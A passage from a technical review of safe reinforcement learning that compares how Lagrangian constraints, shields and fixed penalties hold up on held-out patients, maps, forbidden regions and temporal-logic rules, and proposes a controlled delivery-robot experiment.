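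One of the eight was PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm. Its time in range fell from 85.3% on the training patients to 75.2% on the new ones, missing the requirement of more than 80%. Its risk index rose from 4.07 to 6.23, when it had to stay below 5. Across the seven algorithms that had met both limits in training, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points and the risk index rose by 1.6 to 2.8.

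A wider margin in training helped little. Constrained Update Projection had the lowest risk index in training, 3.27, but its index rose to 5.88 on new patients. This was slightly worse than the result for Constrained Policy Optimization, whose training index was closer to the limit.

This is a clear constraint gap, but performance also got worse, and the study does not show that constraints generalize worse than reward. The two measures use different scales, so which one appears to worsen more depends on how performance is expressed. For PPO-Lagrangian, the risk index rose by 53% while time in range fell by 12%, but that same fall is a 69% rise in time out of range, from 14.7% to 24.8%. Both measures also come from the same glucose readings, so they were bound to move together.

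The test used new patients and also lengthened episodes from one day to seven, so some of the gap may come from errors having more time to build up.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield at test time without retraining the policies. A neural network predicts the patient's glucose for up to two hours after each of the policy's most likely insulin doses, combined with each possible meal. The shield adapts to a new patient by fitting a small set of weights to that patient's data. If predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, ten above the clinical limit of 70, the shield makes that action less likely. It treats predictions of high glucose similarly.

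The extra ten units guarantee that, if the network overestimates glucose by more than 10 with probability at most α, an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above for the prediction period with probability at least 1 − α. The shield in the experiments was weaker. It made risky actions unlikely but did not rule them out, and it paused its predictions when glucose was between 60 and 80, a range that includes the limit of 70, because it tended to overreact there.

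Still, the shield raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 points for type 2 diabetes with a pump, 8 for type 1 and 4 for type 2 without a pump, and the algorithm met both limits in all three. Working back from the reported gains, only 2 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type met both limits without the shield, and 14 did with it.

The shield did little to improve the weakest policies. Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization stayed at about 35% time in range for type 1 diabetes, since the shield mostly chooses among actions that the policy already favours. For type 2 diabetes without a pump, three algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, had more variable glucose with the shield. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often made things worse. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, and the cycle repeated.

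### New layouts

Agents can also fail when only the map changes. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 5×5 grids, each with one goal and one lava cell in varying positions. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering lava and 0 if time ran out. The basic agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action. After training on 1,000 grids, it still entered lava on some new ones.

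A larger penalty for entering lava would probably not have solved this. Lava ends the episode, so entering it never benefits the agent, whatever the penalty. The agent had not learned to recognize the danger of lava in every arrangement.

Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes significantly. So did adding a blocker, a classifier that learned from the training episodes which actions led straight into lava. Like a shield, the blocker rejects any action it classifies as catastrophic, and the agent tries the next best. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with the blocker reached the goal on fewer new grids than the basic agent did. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker also rejected safe moves.

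Averaging gave no significant improvement in CoinRun, a platform game with lava pits. The fatal action in this game is a jump, and the agent falls several steps later, when it is too late to prevent the fall. The reward may have contributed to the problem, because the penalty was 5 for both falling into lava and running out of time, although the researchers regarded only the lava as unacceptable.

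They then tried using the agents' uncertainty to decide when to call a human. Disagreement among five agents helped predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only ten levels. It helped less for falls ten steps ahead, where a warning would be more useful, and less after training on more levels.

An agent can also appear safe on new maps because it hardly moves. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that also uses a vision-language model, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description. In training, images that resemble an imminent crash raise the Lagrange multiplier even before the car has hit anything. The final version gives less weight to images for which the model's scores are uncertain.

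The main test used a simulated racing car on a track with eight barricades. The car incurred cost when it touched a barrier, and its budget was 25 units of cost over 1,000 time steps. An episode counted as a catastrophe if the cost exceeded 100.

| New maps | PPO-Lagrangian | With early warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 2% | 8% |
| Episodes over budget | 18% | 18% |

PPO-Lagrangian's average return on these maps was only about 0.10, so the car made almost no progress. The paper contrasts this with a training return of about 40, but its tables list PPO-Lagrangian's training return as 0.7. The car seems never to have learned to drive, which makes this a poor test of whether its safety generalized. It still went over budget in 18% of episodes, so staying nearly still was not reliably safe. The difference in catastrophes is also too uncertain to interpret because there were only two PPO-Lagrangian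 training runs.

The new method's returns also need careful interpretation. Its training adds a bonus at each step for images that match a favourable description. At the weight used, an average match of 0.6 would add 60 points per episode even if the car stood still. Versions that did not discount uncertain images scored about 64 in training on all three tracks, regardless of the number of obstacles. This suggests that the reported return includes the bonus, which would make it a poor measure of progress.

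Early warnings helped most clearly in MetaDrive, a road-driving simulator. On new roads of medium difficulty, they cut catastrophes from 41% of episodes to 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 26 percentage points for the reduction. There was no clear difference on easy or hard roads. With the warnings, 35% of episodes on the medium roads still went over budget, so the method reduced violations but was far from guaranteeing that the constraint would be met.

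Tetteh and Fleming also found that their first MetaDrive test had not held anything out. The simulator had 100 scenarios by default. It divided higher scenario numbers by 100 and used the remainder, so "new" scenarios 10,000 to 10,019 were actually scenarios 0 to 19, which overlapped with training. They increased the number of scenarios to 10,000, but the same rule still turns the test numbers into 0 to 19, so the test scenarios are new only if training never used them.

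### Larger and more numerous forbidden regions

Sometimes the map stays the same but the operator adds or enlarges a forbidden area. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) handles this with RADT, a transformer that takes as input the goal and the position and size of each region to avoid. It accepts any number of regions.

RADT learns from the recorded movements of a random policy, without a reward or cost function. The training procedure treats the final position in each recording as the goal and makes two copies of the recording. One copy lists regions that the path missed and is labeled "success", while the other lists regions that the path crossed and is labeled "failure". At test time, the operator supplies the real goal and regions and asks for "success".

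In the first test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point while staying out of a box. The box was virtual, so the arm could pass through it. RADT was trained with boxes up to 0.16 wide and then tested on larger ones. The main competitor, a goal-conditioned method with a Lagrange multiplier, could not accept a new box size and had to be retrained for each one. Each cell gives the share of time steps inside the box, then the share of episodes that reached the goal.

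| Box width | RADT, not retrained | Lagrangian method, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4.9%, 98.9% | 1.1%, 95.0% |
| 0.18 | 10.7%, 97.8% | 11.0%, 95.0% |
| 0.20 | 16.4%, 98.3% | 25.5%, 95.5% |
| 0.22 | 24.7%, 98.9% | 38.7%, 94.4% |
| 0.24 | 40.9%, 100% | 45.7%, 96.4% |

Larger boxes are harder to avoid, at least for methods that learn from random movements. RADT's cost rose eightfold as the boxes grew, while its success rate stayed near 100%. The retrained method's cost rose even more, although it had trained on every box size. Without that comparison, RADT's column would look like strong evidence that constraints generalize worse than reward.

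The arm also spent 41% of its time inside the largest box, which would be unacceptable if the box stood for a person. Li and Zitnik set no budget and treat reaching the goal and avoiding the region as two objectives to trade off, because some uses, such as routing around roadworks, tolerate a crossing.

The experiment included Cao and colleagues' two-policy recovery method, which had clearly beaten a Lagrangian baseline in its own tests. This time it did worse than the Lagrangian method, spending 36% of its time in the box at the training width, compared with 1.1%. All the data came from a random policy. The recovery method had also exceeded its limit in Cao and colleagues' tests, but only when most of the data exceeded it.

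In a second test, RADT was trained on mazes with three forbidden regions and tested on mazes with more. In the simplest maze with seven regions, it spent 12.7% of its time in them, the same as the Lagrangian method retrained for seven, and reached the goal more often (83% against 78%). With ten regions, it still avoided them about as well as the best retrained method. For this kind of change, using RADT without retraining seems to have reduced performance very little.

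Li and Zitnik also applied RADT to a model of gene activity in developing heart cells, where the task was to move a cell to a target state without passing through a chosen intermediate state. From one starting state, RADT avoided the forbidden state entirely by taking a longer route. From another, every path seemed to pass through the forbidden state, and RADT only reduced the time spent there. If so, no policy could have met a budget of zero from that starting state, and violating it would not be a failure of generalization.

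### New rules

A rule can also set the order in which an agent may do things. For example, a robot might have to stay out of the green zone until it has visited blue, and then out of yellow until it reaches magenta. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) test whether an agent can follow such instructions, written in temporal logic, without having trained on them.

Their system, GenZ-LTL, works in four steps.

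1. It translates the instruction into an automaton, which tracks how much of the instruction the robot has completed.
2. From the automaton's current state, it extracts possible subgoals. Each consists of something to reach and a set of things to avoid on the way.
3. One policy pursues the most promising subgoal. When the robot reaches it, the automaton moves on and the system picks another.
4. If a subgoal takes too long, the system assumes it may be impossible and tries an alternative.

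The policy trains on subgoals drawn at random from all possible subgoals. The constraint applies to the worst moment of an attempt, so safe steps cannot offset an unsafe one. A neural network sets a separate Lagrange multiplier for each combination of state and subgoal, so different goals don't have to share one multiplier.

The system also replaces the policy's separate sensors for blue, green and yellow with one reading for the thing to reach and another for the things to avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach green, avoid blue" then look alike to the policy, which makes generalization much easier. With separate sensors, the number of cases to learn would grow exponentially with the number of colours.

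Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four methods that include no explicit safety constraint. They used a grid of letters and a simulated robot among coloured zones, with 500 attempts at each of 16 unseen instructions. The table gives the success rate, then the violation rate, for GenZ-LTL and three of the four methods.

| Unseen instructions | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | LTL2Action |
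|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, simpler | 98%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 4% | 62%, 7% |
| Grid, more complex | 95%, 0% | 76%, 1% | 82%, 7% | 24%, 20% |
| Robot, simpler | 99%, 1% | 91%, 4% | 94%, 4% | 57%, 17% |
| Robot, more complex | 98%, 1% | 87%, 3% | 70%, 0% | 12%, 17% |

A method can have a low violation rate and still fail to complete its tasks. On the more complex robot instructions, RAD-embeddings hardly ever broke a rule but left 30% of attempts unfinished. On one of these instructions, LTL2Action had a violation rate of 2% and a success rate of 3%. GenZ-LTL had few violations and a high success rate, so inactivity cannot explain its low violation rate.

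Differences were larger on instructions with no end, such as "keep visiting blue and green, and never enter yellow or magenta". These tests ran for ten times the training length. The robot controlled by GenZ-LTL broke the rule in 3% to 7% of attempts, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL.

This is some of the best evidence that a learned constraint can carry over to new tasks, but only the combinations of subgoals were new, because training could include every individual subgoal. The methods also differed in more than the constraint. In a separate test with a forbidden zone between the robot and its target, adding the constraint improved safety, and simplifying the observations improved performance further, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

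The rates are also imprecise, even when reported as 0%. Two violations in 500 attempts would round to 0%, and the true rate could then be slightly above 1%, which would still be too high for an authorization rule.

### Comparing the three approaches

Lagrangian methods, shields and fixed penalties are given different information, so comparisons between them are rarely on equal terms. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* notes that its Lagrangian baselines need neither a model of the dynamics nor a description of the safe states, both of which many shields require. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) acknowledges that its shield, which is given a backup controller in advance, makes stronger assumptions than its Lagrangian baseline.

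The table brings together results on held-out cases, including Shen's test of a language-model agent.

| Method and test | What it needs to know | Held out | Reward or task success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, diabetes | cost signal and budget in training | patients | time in range fell from 85% to 75% | risk index rose from 4.07 to 6.23 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, racing car | cost signal and budget in training | maps | almost no progress | 18% of episodes over budget |
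| GenZ-LTL, with a multiplier for each state | violation signal in training, and sensors for each region | combinations of rules | 95% to 99% success | 0% to 1% |
| Shield added to PPO-Lagrangian, diabetes | glucose predictor, safe range, data from the new patient | patients | time in range rose by 4 to 14 points | risk index fell by 1.1 to 2.4 |
| Learned blocker, lava grids | labelled examples of catastrophes | layouts | fewer grids solved after training on more than 100 | fewer catastrophes |
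| Fixed penalty of 1, lava grids | violation signal in training | layouts | some new grids unsolved | catastrophes even after 1,000 training grids |
| Fixed penalty of 1, language-model agent | violation signal in training | changing evidence rules | all agents finished the work | safe completion 89%, against 67% untrained |

Most of the rows come from different tasks and use different measures, so the table does not show how the three approaches rank. Only two pairs of rows can be compared directly. Adding the glucose shield to PPO-Lagrangian improved both reward and safety. On the lava grids, adding the blocker to the agent trained with a fixed penalty reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids the agent also solved fewer new grids.

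*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compares all three approaches on one task. The agent drives through a simulated town and chooses at each intersection which one to drive to next. In half the episodes, pedestrians block the shortest route. The shield estimates the probability that a whole stretch of road will be safe and makes the agent less likely to choose risky ones.

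On the larger map, agents trained with six penalties from 0.1 to 1 never learned to reach the goal, and all had a return of zero. They had about 140 to 147 violations during training, compared with 773 for the chosen Lagrangian agent, so judging by violations alone would favour the penalty. The shielded agent did learn to reach the goal, with 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent when the shield learned alongside the policy, and almost none when the shield was trained beforehand. On the smaller map, all three approaches reached the goal, and learning the shield alongside the policy reduced violations by about 80% compared with either of the other approaches.

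However, the start and goal never changed, and the researchers counted violations during training. The shield also received correct safety rules and error-free sensor readings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also doesn't test a new goal. In its experiment, an agent with only a penalty of 1 for entering lava eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, while shielded agents rarely fell in.

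### An experiment that changes only the goal

A brief search found no study that compares all three approaches while changing only the goal. Of the nearest tests, the one by Feng and colleagues changed only the reward in their four-room grid and compared an adjusted multiplier with fixed ones, but did not include a shield. SCARED was tested on new goals and new obstacle positions together, CORMA on new budgets, and the adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues on new dynamics and extra obstacles.

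Such an experiment could use the delivery robot. The streets, the dynamics and the collision cost would stay fixed, and every trip would last the same number of steps, so that the robot would not spend more time on the road when an address was distant. The experiment would train three policies with the same algorithm on the same addresses, one with a Lagrange multiplier, one with a fixed penalty and one with a shield.

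The test should use two sets of held-out addresses. One should come from the same distribution as the training addresses. In the other, a dangerous shortcut should earn more reward than it did on any training address, since theory predicts that a fixed penalty or a shared multiplier can then be too small. Each method should also be used to train a policy directly on the held-out addresses for comparison, because some of the extra cost may come from harder tasks, as with the robot arm and its growing box, and would remain even after training on them.

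**Matched scales.** Reward and cost need a common scale. One option is to set 0 at the result for staying parked and 1 at the result for the policy that maximizes reward and ignores collisions. For the earlier robot, parking gives a reward of 0 with 0.05 collisions, and the alley gives a reward of 10 with 0.5 collisions. A fall in reward of 1 and a rise in collisions of 0.045 would then both count as a change of 0.1. The experimenters should also set a minimum reward, with the same margin in training as the collision budget. Otherwise the constraint could fail more often merely because it has a threshold and reward does not.

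**Results for each goal.** The experiment should report how many addresses exceed the budget and by how much, not just the average violation rate. If the true rate at an address is 5%, 300 trips are enough to estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points and so distinguish it from a budget of 10%. With 300 addresses, this takes 90,000 trips per policy, which is practical in a simulator. Each method also needs several training runs, because results can vary widely between them.

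To help readers spot policies that avoid violations by staying inactive, every table of violations should include the share of trips that end in a delivery, with a permanently parked robot as a reference. Collisions per delivery would also help, because a policy with some collisions and no deliveries could not pass as safe by that measure.

The shield should run twice, once with an exact model of the streets and once with a model learned only from training trips. With an exact model, theory guarantees that the shield will work for a new address. The run with the learned model would show how much of that protection remains when the robot reaches streets where it has little or no data.
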